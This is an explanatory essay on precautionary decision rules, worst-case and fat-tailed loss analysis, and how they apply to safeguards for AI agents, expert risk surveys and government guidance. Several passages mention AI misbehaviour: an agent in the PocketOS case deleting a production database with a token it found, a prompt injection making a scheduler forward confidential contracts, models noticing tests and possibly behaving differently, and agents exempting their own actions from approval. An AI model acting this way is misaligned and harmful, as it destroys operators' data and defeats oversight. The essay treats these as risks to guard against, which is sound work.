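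The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the weak one, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one at the 1998 Wingspread Conference. Under their version, people should take precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and whoever wants to go ahead with an activity bears the burden of proof.

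Under the weak version, the support company can't refuse to protect its database merely because nobody has proved that the agent will destroy it, but it can still decide that a particular safeguard costs too much. Under the strong version, the company would have to show that the agent is safe before letting it delete data. The difficulty depends on the standard of proof. The company would need 3,000 years of records without a loss to show that the chance of disaster is below 0.1% a year, but it might need only a day to show that engineers can restore the database from a backup the agent can't reach.

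### Gardiner's four conditions

Neither version specifies how bad or how plausible a threat must be. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Gardiner defended a narrower rule. He argued that it is reasonable to use maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, when four conditions hold:

1. The decision maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. The decision maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
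3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The first three come from Rawls. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's illustration, in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because another $50 isn't worth the danger. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, A might be better.

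Sunstein objects that the conditions come close to making the rule trivial, because people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe when they would give up very little to do so. The hard cases are those where safety requires a large sacrifice. He imagines a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, with no known odds. Maximin would require banning it, although society could easily absorb the loss. Sunstein therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would give up to avoid it. People can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities.

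In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that preventing it is worthwhile even at a tiny probability. Expected harm gives the same answer there, so maximin adds nothing. In the third, the probabilities have a "fat tail", which makes very bad outcomes more likely than merely bad ones. An operator that knew this could use expected shortfall. The fourth is the only one where maximin can guide a decision and the other methods can't, because nobody can assign probabilities at all.

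Sunstein acknowledges that complete ignorance is rare. When people at least know the limits of the probability or the benefit, he suggests a breakeven analysis. Removing the support agent's permission to delete data (C) costs $30,000 a year and prevents a $40 million loss, so it pays for itself if the chance of that loss is above 0.075% a year. That figure falls within the engineers' range of 0.01% to 1%, so the analysis doesn't settle whether to adopt C. If the database were worth $400 million, the breakeven point would be 0.0075%, which is below the whole range. C would then be worth its cost, and the company wouldn't need a precautionary rule to justify it.

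Another critic, Bognar, argues that Gardiner's rule is redundant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claims that people would reach the same decisions by treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximizing expected utility. But equal odds are arbitrary because they depend on how the outcomes are listed. They would give the support company a 50% chance of losing its database this year, or two in three if it listed loss by accident and loss by attack separately.

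*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the first of Gardiner's conditions. It argues that aversion to risk justifies the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown odds does. If so, a company might reasonably give extra weight to a disaster even when it knows the probability, and Gardiner's conditions would describe only the clearest cases for caution.

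### Harm that spreads

Taleb and colleagues instead base the decision on whether the harm could spread through a whole system. They think an analyst can often judge this from how the parts are connected, without estimating any odds. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would be local and scientists have studied the risks extensively. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants and are already in much of the food supply.

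The debate over the crops shows a weakness in this test, whichever side is right. The test covers only whether harm could spread, and leaves out what people lose by avoiding it. Gardiner also considered the crops a good case for maximin, but Sunstein writes that such examples now "look badly out of date", and that strict regulation could deprive very poor people of cheap food. Taleb and colleagues reply that hunger has other causes and other remedies, and compare the argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

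Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend barriers and fewer connections rather than additional protective measures, because anything added to a complicated system can have unexpected effects. An operator worried about an agent's access to a database could revoke the agent's credential or assign a second agent to watch it. But the second agent would need access to much of the same data, and an attacker could mislead it too.

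### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". He wrote in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that this is the trouble with it, not that it is wrong.

Suppose a hospital's agent can spot dangerous drug combinations. If it has permission to cancel orders, it might cancel a drug that a patient needs to survive. If it doesn't, a dangerous order might stand until morning and kill a patient. A rule against any choice that might kill a patient forbids both giving the permission and withholding it.

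Defenders reply that this objection depends on an unusually crude version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That reply doesn't resolve the hospital case, since a patient could die either way. The philosopher Steel has a better answer, which he calls proportionality. It requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the same precaution it recommends, and that people choose the least burdensome precaution that passes this test.

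The hospital could have the agent alert a pharmacist on night duty, who can cancel the order within minutes. This guards against the dangerous order without giving the agent the power to cancel the essential one. If the hospital has no pharmacist at night, it has to compare the two dangers, and it can't determine which is worse by precaution alone.

The philosopher Manson raised a related problem. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, it can justify anything, even rejecting the precaution, because someone can always imagine the precaution leading to a catastrophe. For example, a god might severely punish people who are too careful. Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to exclude such possibilities. Resnik, another defender of precaution, would require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a precedent or a close analogy.

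Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low, although the rule is supposed to be for people who have no probabilities. But a rough judgment is easier to make than an estimate. An engineer can confirm that an agent holds a credential that can delete the production database, and in the PocketOS case an agent used one. That is enough to make the threat realistic, even if nobody can say whether it will happen once in 100 years or once in 10,000.

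### When the precaution does harm

The philosopher Hansson's example of a dying lake shows that people may disagree about which option is cautious. Nobody fully understands why the lake is dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the land animals that drink there. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| Choice | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst score | Largest regret |
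|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst result of adding iron is a dead lake and sick animals, while minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson considers maximin the more precautionary rule. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it accounts for lost benefits.

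Restricting an agent can have the same drawback as the iron if staff rely on work the agent can no longer do. Sunstein adds that banning a new technology might prevent an unlikely but enormous benefit, which he calls a "miracle". He warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. An even-handed assessment would count improbable successes as well as improbable disasters, though the successes matter less if a disaster would prevent anyone from enjoying them.

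Steel answers by examining past cases that critics had described as excessive precaution. He found that regulators had often done nothing, and that when they had acted, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delays in responding to real threats, by contrast, had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm. Steel attributes this pattern to politics, in which influential groups gain in the short term while the harm is uncertain or falls on people far away.

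His evidence comes from public health and the environment, and it applies better to some harms from agents than to others. The support company has good reason to protect its own database, because it would bear the loss. It has less reason to protect the customers whose data the agent might leak, or the strangers whose systems it might damage. The case for a precautionary rule is stronger for those harms, because the company profits from the agent while other people bear much of the risk.

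### A meeting scheduler and a hospital agent

Gardiner's conditions lead to opposite conclusions for two agents. One schedules a company's meetings and can only see when employees are free and send them invitations. The other can change medication orders in a hospital's patient records. For both, the cautious option is to let the agent propose changes and have a person make them.

The scheduler sends 2,000 invitations a month and people soon complain about double bookings, so the company can count the mistakes and estimate their probability reliably enough. The hospital can also count everyday errors, but it has no comparable record of the rare event that matters most, such as a fault or an attack that changes the doses of every patient on a ward.

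The gains from letting the agents act alone also differ in importance. Spending 30 seconds to approve each of the scheduler's invitations would take about 17 hours a month and remove much of the reason for having a scheduler. A hospital pharmacist who spent a minute on each of 200 changes would need more than three hours a day. That is a real expense, but the agent would still do most of the work, and few hospitals would risk patients' lives to save that time.

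The scheduler's bad outcomes are acceptable, because people can rearrange a missed meeting. A hospital can't accept a ward full of wrong doses.

The scheduler's worst case is less realistic than the hospital agent's. A double booking could in theory kill someone by keeping a surgeon from an operation, but only if nobody there noticed that the surgeon was missing. The hospital agent could do great harm with a short series of valid commands. The hospital therefore has good reason to use maximin and keep the agent from changing orders directly, while the company can choose the scheduler's safeguards by expected harm.

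An agent that can switch equipment on a power grid is a harder case. Its worst outcome is a spreading blackout, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that. But some faults need a response within a fraction of a second, so waiting for human approval could cause the blackout that approval was supposed to prevent. Grids already have automatic relays that respond this fast by following fixed rules. While the relays do that job, the operator gives up little by requiring approval for the agent's slower decisions. If the agent replaced the relays, requiring approval would delay the fast responses too, and Gardiner's second condition would fail.

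These conclusions depend on what each agent can access. If the company lets its scheduler read and send all its employees' email, it would have to apply the conditions again, because a stranger's invitation could contain a prompt injection that makes the agent forward confidential contracts.

The hospital also has to apply them to all its agents together. Sunstein asks readers to imagine a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards with unknown odds. If the hospital had 20 agents that each needed as much review as the first, the reviews would take the equivalent of more than eight full-time pharmacists. A workload that is small for one agent could then take staff away from patients.

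### The worst-case requirement in US environmental law

The law once required US federal agencies to analyse worst cases. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires them to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which oversees these studies, issued a rule for when an agency lacked important information and couldn't obtain it at a reasonable cost. If the agency proceeded anyway, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

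Opponents of pesticide spraying on public land in the Pacific Northwest used the worst-case analysis requirement effectively in court, and federal agencies lobbied to change it. In 1983, CEQ proposed applying it only above some minimum probability. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended the existing rule as a simple requirement for rare but important circumstances. CEQ dropped the proposal after other critics objected that it would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters.

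Two years later, CEQ (1985) proposed ending the requirement. It was concerned that courts were making agencies go beyond the "rule of reason", under which they need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. Critics had pointed out that anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist and expert on risk perception, told CEQ that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". CEQ also thought that agencies were spending a lot of time and money on analyses that decision makers didn't find useful.

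CEQ (1986) withdrew the requirement for worst-case analysis, concluding that it "can breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't pure conjecture, and they had to report responsible opposing views. CEQ encouraged them to estimate probabilities when the figures were fairly reliable, but didn't require it. It therefore adopted a test of plausibility, much like Gardiner's fourth condition, rather than a test of expected harm.

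The change reached the Supreme Court in a dispute over a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte in Washington State. A lower court had ruled that the Forest Service must analyse the worst that could happen to the local mule deer, even though CEQ had withdrawn its rule. The justices unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). They found that the Act required agencies to deal with uncertainty but did not require a worst-case analysis. They also accepted that CEQ had good reasons for the change, including the concern that the old rule overemphasized highly speculative harms.

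The ruling is not strong evidence against using the worst case to choose safeguards. The justices said that the old rule may well have been a permissible way to apply the Act. The Act also requires agencies only to be well informed, not cautious, so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose every deer. The history does show that it is hard to require a worst-case analysis without defining where the analysis should stop.

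*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes the irony that, five weeks before the decision, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska, overwhelming efforts to contain it. The spill was a powerful reminder to plan for unlikely disasters, but a weaker argument for restoring the old rule, because the new rule also required agencies to consider credible threats such as tanker accidents.

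### Two scenarios for a chemical plant

In 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that defined the worst case for chemical accidents. It requires many plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse both that case and a more likely release.

The EPA fixed the main assumptions for the worst case. The plant assumes a release of the largest amount a single tank or pipe can hold. If the chemical is a toxic gas, the plant assumes all of it escapes within ten minutes, in weather that disperses it slowly. It may count a wall or another barrier that works without power or people, but not sprinklers or shut-off valves. Property insurers reason similarly when they estimate a maximum foreseeable loss. For the more likely release, such as a leak from a split hose, the plant may assume that its sprinklers and other active equipment work.

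If the worst case wouldn't reach the public and the process has had no recent accident with serious effects off the site, the plant faces lighter requirements and doesn't need to analyse the second, more likely scenario. For other processes, that second scenario gives emergency planners a realistic release to prepare for. The plant doesn't have to estimate the probability of either scenario.

Fixed assumptions largely resolve the complaint that someone can always imagine something worse. They also make the official worst case less severe than the true one, because they leave out the possibility that two tanks could fail at once. The EPA accepted that limitation to get a calculation that every plant can do and an inspector can check.

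The support company could do something similar. For its worst case, it might assume that an attacker controls the agent for an hour and every filter and reviewer fails, but the limits on the agent's permissions and spending hold. The attacker could then leak the customer data and destroy the database, which would cost $43 million. If the agent had no permission to delete data, the loss would be $3 million plus whatever refunds the spending limit allowed. For its more likely scenario, the company might assume that the agent misreads a policy and issues 200 wrong refunds before anyone notices, which would cost $10,000.

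The worst case is easier to calculate for a chemical plant, because a tank can't hold more than its capacity. An AI agent can find access that nobody meant to give it. PocketOS's agent found a token that would not have been on a list of its intended permissions, so the list would have missed the worst thing the agent could do.

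## What happens when an agent's worst case cannot be bounded?

If an agent can reach the internet, the damage it does can spread to other companies, and nobody can say with confidence where it would stop. Both ways of ranking safeguards have trouble with a loss that has no known limit, because expected harm can be infinite and the worst case can be the same for every agent.

### Losses with no finite average

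Expected harm is an average, and for some kinds of loss the average is infinite. The best-known example is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)ᵅ, for x of at least m

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is above 1, the average loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1), where m is the smallest possible loss. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. With an exponent of 0.7, for example, losses ten times as large are about a fifth as common, so losses between $10 million and $100 million add more to the average than losses between $1 million and $10 million, and each further tenfold range adds more still.

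When the expected loss is infinite, the average of the recorded losses keeps growing as records accumulate, as Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. With a tail exponent of 0.7, ten times as many records typically make the average about 2.7 times as high, so a company that waited for more data would only see its estimate rise.

The world's money is finite, as Chen and Wang accept, so no company can lose an infinite amount. But they warn that cutting off the tail of the loss distribution can give varying or even misleading results. The table shows why, for incidents that each cost at least $10,000.

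| Most that one incident can cost | Average cost if α = 0.7 | Average cost if α = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $109,000 | $38,000 |
| $1 billion | $1.03 million | $49,000 |
| $1 trillion | $8.35 million | $51,200 |
| No limit | Infinite | $51,700 |

Raising the limit above $1 billion hardly changes the average with the higher exponent, but with the lower one, the average depends mainly on the limit. In that case, a company can't calculate its expected harm without first deciding how bad the worst case could be.

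The two exponents in the table come from research on cyber losses. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the exponent between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had infinite averages, whatever the business sector. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimated an exponent of 1.24, which gives a finite average, and concluded that cyber risk is insurable. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) found that estimates vary considerably with the statistical method, and raised the possibility that the way companies record losses makes the tail look heavier than it is.

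The evidence points to a very heavy tail but doesn't show whether the exponent is above or below 1. It also comes from ordinary cyber incidents from before companies used agents widely.

If expected harm is infinite, safeguards can't be ranked by how much of it they remove. Halving the chance of the loss leaves the expected harm infinite, so it seems to achieve nothing, while capping the loss seems to be worth any price. Chen and Wang describe a comparison that still works. One safeguard is better than another if, for every amount, such as $1 million or $1 billion, it leaves a lower chance of losing more than that amount. This holds even if both averages are infinite, so halving the chance of a loss is better than doing nothing. But the test can't rank a safeguard that prevents many small losses against one that prevents a few huge ones.

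Sharing risk can also make very large bills more likely. Suppose ten companies with independent Pareto losses agree to split the total equally. If the exponent is 1.24, each company becomes about 42% less likely to face a very large bill. If the exponent is 0.7, each becomes twice as likely to face one, because it now pays part of any disaster that hits the other nine. The pool that made insurance affordable for the support company worked because no customer could lose more than $40 million.

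A company that operates an agent can't lose more than it owns, so if it counts only its own losses, it will calculate a finite worst case even when the total harm has no known limit.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed how climate policy could face an infinite expected loss, a result he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how much the climate could change, and Weitzman showed that this can give the probability distribution for warming a fat tail even if the underlying variation has a thin one. Extreme warming could also make people very poor, and an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If its value rises without limit as their income approaches zero, and the tail is fat enough, then a dollar saved for the future has infinite expected value. This seems to imply that society should give up almost everything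 today to guard against catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a disaster cuts people's income to a tenth or less, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it cuts it to a hundredth or less, and so on, and that each tenfold fall in income makes an extra dollar worth 1,000 times as much. The expected value of an extra dollar is then infinite. If incomes cannot fall below a hundredth of today's level, the expected value is about 300 times the dollar's value today. If they cannot fall below a thousandth, it is about 3,000 times. Weitzman recognized that a real analysis needs a limit like this and that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

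William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under two restrictive conditions, a very fat tail and a very strong aversion to poverty. In the example, if an extra dollar were worth only ten times as much to someone on a tenth of today's income, the dollar's expected value would be only twice its value today. The expected value would also be finite if the chance of falling to a tenth were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of falling to a hundredth were 1 in 100 million. Nordhaus also doubted that society places unlimited value on avoiding a tiny chance of ruin.

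Weitzman's point about limited data applies well to AI agents, because operators have few records and the models keep changing. His point about poverty applies only if an agent could ruin a whole society. Losing a $40 million database wouldn't do that, so the support company can't use the theorem to justify unlimited spending to protect it.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Even without a fat tail, a single far-fetched possibility can dominate an expected-harm calculation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but however low a probability you give the promise, the stranger can offer a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher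 expected value.

A vendor selling a $30,000 filter could try the same thing on the support company by claiming that the agent might cause $1 quadrillion of damage without it. If the company puts the chance at one in a billion, the filter prevents $1 million of expected harm. If it puts the chance at one in a trillion, the filter prevents only $1,000, but the vendor can then describe a worse disaster. The company could assign lower probabilities to bigger claims, but this solves the problem only if the probabilities fall faster than the claimed damage grows, and the company may have no evidence that they should.

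The St Petersburg game raised a similar difficulty in the 18th century. A player flips a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. Yet Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot of it. This gives the game a finite value, but the value becomes infinite again if the prizes grow fast enough.

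Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 as the cut-off, since that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and such men didn't worry about it. With that cut-off, only the first 13 flips count and the St Petersburg game is worth $13. The same cut-off would let the company ignore the vendor's quadrillion-dollar disaster.

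The main objection is that whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how people divide it up. The support company's 0.1% annual chance of losing its database is well above Buffon's cut-off, but the chance on any one day is about 1 in 365,000. If the company decided each morning whether to let the agent keep its permission to delete data, it would ignore the risk every time. Similarly, a thousand companies could each ignore a risk of 1 in 20,000, although together they would have about a 5% chance of at least one disaster. Adding up the risk before applying the cut-off helps, but someone must then decide how many years and companies to include.

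### When every agent has the same worst case

A strict worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so fat tails don't affect it, but it can rank options only if their worst cases differ. Suppose the support company accepts that an agent with internet access and strong hacking skills could do unlimited damage. The worst case is then the same whether the company halves wrong refunds (A), halves the likelihood of a leak (B) or removes the agent's permission to delete data (C). A meeting scheduler with the same model and internet access has that worst case too.

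With a worst case of $100 million, the worst-case rule could favor A because A saved $50,000 on refunds, but subtracting $50,000 from an unlimited loss still leaves an unlimited loss. The rule can then favor only measures that make the unlimited loss impossible, such as shutting the agent down, and it would favor them at any price. Minimax regret also fails, because it subtracts one loss from another and the difference between two unlimited losses is undefined.

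### Why an agent's limits are hard to estimate

The company can estimate the most damage its agent could do, but a new model can make that estimate out of date. If the company reviews its safeguards once a year and switches its agent to a much more capable model a month after a review, it will rely on the old estimate for 11 months. Attackers' tools also improve, at a speed that is hard to predict. Nagaraj and Lee treat that speed as the main unknown in their model of attack and defence, and say that tests of AI models' hacking skills will eventually have to measure it.

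Agents can also combine harmless tools in harmful ways. Changing a customer's email address and resetting a password are routine jobs for a support agent, but together they can let a thief take over the account. An agent with ten tools has a trillion possible sequences of tool calls over 12 steps, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The damage also depends on how many copies of the agent are running, since one fault in a shared model can affect them all. Using several models doesn't remove this risk completely. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents can still fail together if they rely more heavily on one another's decisions during a crisis.

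Records of past attacks may not reveal this danger. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, criminals who want a low-risk profit mostly attack individual companies, while an attacker who wants to cause disruption prefers the shared system. Most records come from the criminals, and the disruptive attacker may leave none until the shared system is attacked, so collecting more records doesn't necessarily improve the estimate.

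Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Some models have remarked during safety tests that they seem to be under evaluation, though this doesn't prove that they are hiding dangerous abilities. If a model can behave differently in tests, its results give only a lower bound on what it can do.

### Estimated limits and imposed limits

An estimated limit is based on what a model seems able to do. Developers use such estimates to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger protection. An imposed limit is based on what the operator allows the agent to reach, such as a payment system that sends at most $10,000 a day or a database account that can't delete anything.

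Imposing a limit on harm makes it possible again to rank safeguards by either worst-case or expected harm. If a payment cap stops any incident from costing more than $1 million, the average in the earlier table is $109,000 even with an exponent of 0.7. The worst case also becomes finite, and other safeguards can lower it.

Imposed limits are also easier to check. An engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a test database. If the attempt fails, that route is closed, at least for now, but the agent may still have others.

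### When imposed limits fail

In the last chapter of their study, Nagaraj and Lee ask how safeguards hold up when attackers' AI tools keep improving. Detection has to improve at the same rate. If k is the yearly cost of adequate detection today, g is the yearly growth in attackers' capability and r is the discount rate, then the total cost of detection in today's money is

k ÷ (r − g)

Nagaraj and Lee set k to 0.5 and r to 10% as an illustration. Detection then costs 5 units if attackers don't improve, 10 if they improve by 5% a year, and 50 if they improve by 9%. If they improve by 10%, no amount of money is enough. Removing a dangerous ability costs 2 units, paid once, however fast attackers improve.

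With a budget of 8 units, the company can't afford detection once attackers improve by more than 3.75% a year. Nagaraj and Lee write that no finite budget is enough above that rate, but their formula gives a cost of 10 units when attackers improve by 5% a year, which a larger budget would cover. The formula exaggerates the cost of detection by assuming that the company runs the agent forever and that better AI doesn't make detection cheaper. It still shows why a company has to keep spending on a monitor after buying it.

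Adding more monitors doesn't help much if they all share a weakness. If their errors have correlation ρ, averaging N monitors reduces the error variance to a fraction (1 − ρ) ÷ N + ρ of a single monitor's. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging 100 monitors leaves 31% of the variance, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Once an operator removes a permission, no attacker can use it, however skilled. But removal closes only that one route. The support company could take away the agent's permission to delete data and still lose its database if the agent found a token in another file, discovered a flaw in the database software or persuaded an engineer to run a harmful command. A more capable agent would be better at all three. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their model leaves out the discovery of entirely new kinds of dangerous ability.

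They do model a company that closes many dangerous routes one at a time while attackers' growing skill opens others. The remaining risk is

risk = starting risk × attackers' capability × e⁻ᶿᴾ

where P is the amount of protection built up and θ is how effective each unit is. With a fixed amount of protection, the risk rises as attackers improve. To hold it steady, the company has to keep adding protection and also replace whatever the new routes have undone.

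Protection's advantage over detection then depends on how many new routes attackers gain as their skill grows. If they gain none, protection becomes overwhelmingly cheaper than detection as attackers' growth rate approaches the discount rate. If they gain some, the cost of protection also grows without limit, and its advantage settles at a fixed ratio. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a company that starts with strong protection against weak attackers drives the risk towards zero, while one that starts with little protection against capable attackers falls further and further behind.

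They also argue that protection discourages attackers from improving. In their model, protection that halves the payoff from an attack also halves what the attacker invests, so the harm falls by three-quarters. That is plausible for an attacker with one target, but a criminal group that can use the same tools against thousands of companies has little reason to invest less because one of them removed a permission.

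An imposed limit is most likely to keep working as models improve if it doesn't depend on an attacker failing to find a flaw. No agent can erase a backup on a disconnected disk, but a more capable one might break into a backup protected by a login. Some agents can't do their jobs under the firmest limits. A coding agent, for example, has to run code, so its operator must rely on software to contain whatever that code does.

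### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Where a limit might fail, someone has to judge how likely failure is and how much harm it would cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

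For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They did this for two scenarios. In one, organizations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the other, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

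| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under existing practices, and every risk at least a 5% chance even with cost-effective efforts. That is surprisingly high for exposure to toxic content, and may partly reflect how many different outcomes counted as catastrophic.

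Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The percentages can't be added because one catastrophe could involve several of the risks.

An operator can't use these figures to calculate the expected harm from its own agent, because they cover the whole world. The study also ranks risks without assessing which safeguards would work or what they would cost, so it doesn't show where additional spending would do the most good.

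In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raised a more basic objection to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, a reliable theory or a good track record. Scientists have records of small asteroid impacts and the physics to extrapolate to large ones, but they have no comparable records or theory for extinction by AI.

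A track record doesn't help either, because nobody can tell from it whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the other is better. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while the median among skilled forecasters was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

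Narayanan and Kapoor also warn of a version of Pascal's wager. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it makes prevention everyone's top priority, so people could use a number with no good basis to justify drastic restrictions. Hickman (2024) disagreed in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but wrote in a personal capacity.

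The objection is strongest for extinction. It is weaker for the Delphi study's catastrophes, which include $100 billion losses, because wars, pandemics and financial crises have caused losses that large. Unreliable estimates are also not evidence that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, but that is also a judgment about an unprecedented event.

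They still recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. How much the dispute matters depends on the cost of the safeguard. Halving the chance of a $100 billion disaster prevents $5 million of expected harm if the chance is 0.01%, and $5 billion if it is 10%. A safeguard that did this for $1 million would be worth buying in either case, but one that cost $1 billion would be worth buying only if the chance were above 2%, and the experts disagree about whether it is.

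## What do current rules for AI agents and frontier models require?

Governments and AI developers have had to write rules even though experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more. Under most of these rules, the severity of the possible harm determines which actions or models need safeguards. Likelihood matters later, when someone judges whether those safeguards are good enough.

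### Advice for companies that use agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies gave the strictest advice in guidance published in May 2026. They want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler tool would suffice or whether the task is worth doing at all.

Likelihood plays a small role in this guidance. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't explain how to combine the three. Elsewhere, they base safeguards on the severity of the possible harm. They say an agent should never take a high-impact action, such as deleting critical records, without a person's prior approval, however rarely it makes mistakes. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made that decision could exempt its own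 actions.

The low-risk rule seems to be mainly about where to begin, since the agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages. Taken literally, the rule would make much of the advice above unnecessary, because a low-risk agent wouldn't be deleting critical records. It would also rule out the support company's agent, which opens customers' accounts and so handles sensitive data. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies want operators to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

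Singapore's IMDA is more willing to trade risk for benefit. In version 1.5 of its framework, also from May 2026, IMDA tells operators to first weigh a proposed use's risks against its benefits. It gives no formula for combining the factors that raise likelihood and impact, and no cut-off. After choosing a use, the operator limits what the agent can access and how freely it can act. IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as blocking a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. The operator then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

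Estimating the likelihood of harm therefore helps an operator decide whether to use an agent and, later, whether to accept the remaining risk. Between those two decisions, the operator can limit what the agent does without estimating likelihood. For example, the drug company MSD by default confines the agents in its vendors' software to that software. Bank of Singapore's agents draft memos about where customers' wealth came from, but can't approve a customer.

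IMDA considers constant human oversight impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval at selected points. Most of these involve severe or irreversible actions, but one applies to unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. That trigger depends on how rare the behaviour is, so it can catch problems nobody thought to list as severe.

Dayos, the automation company that sorted its IT requests without scoring likelihood, lets its agent handle 60% of them without an engineer. The person who made each request confirms the agent's proposed solution, and a reviewer later audits a sample. According to IMDA, errors on these requests do no lasting damage because every action is reversible.

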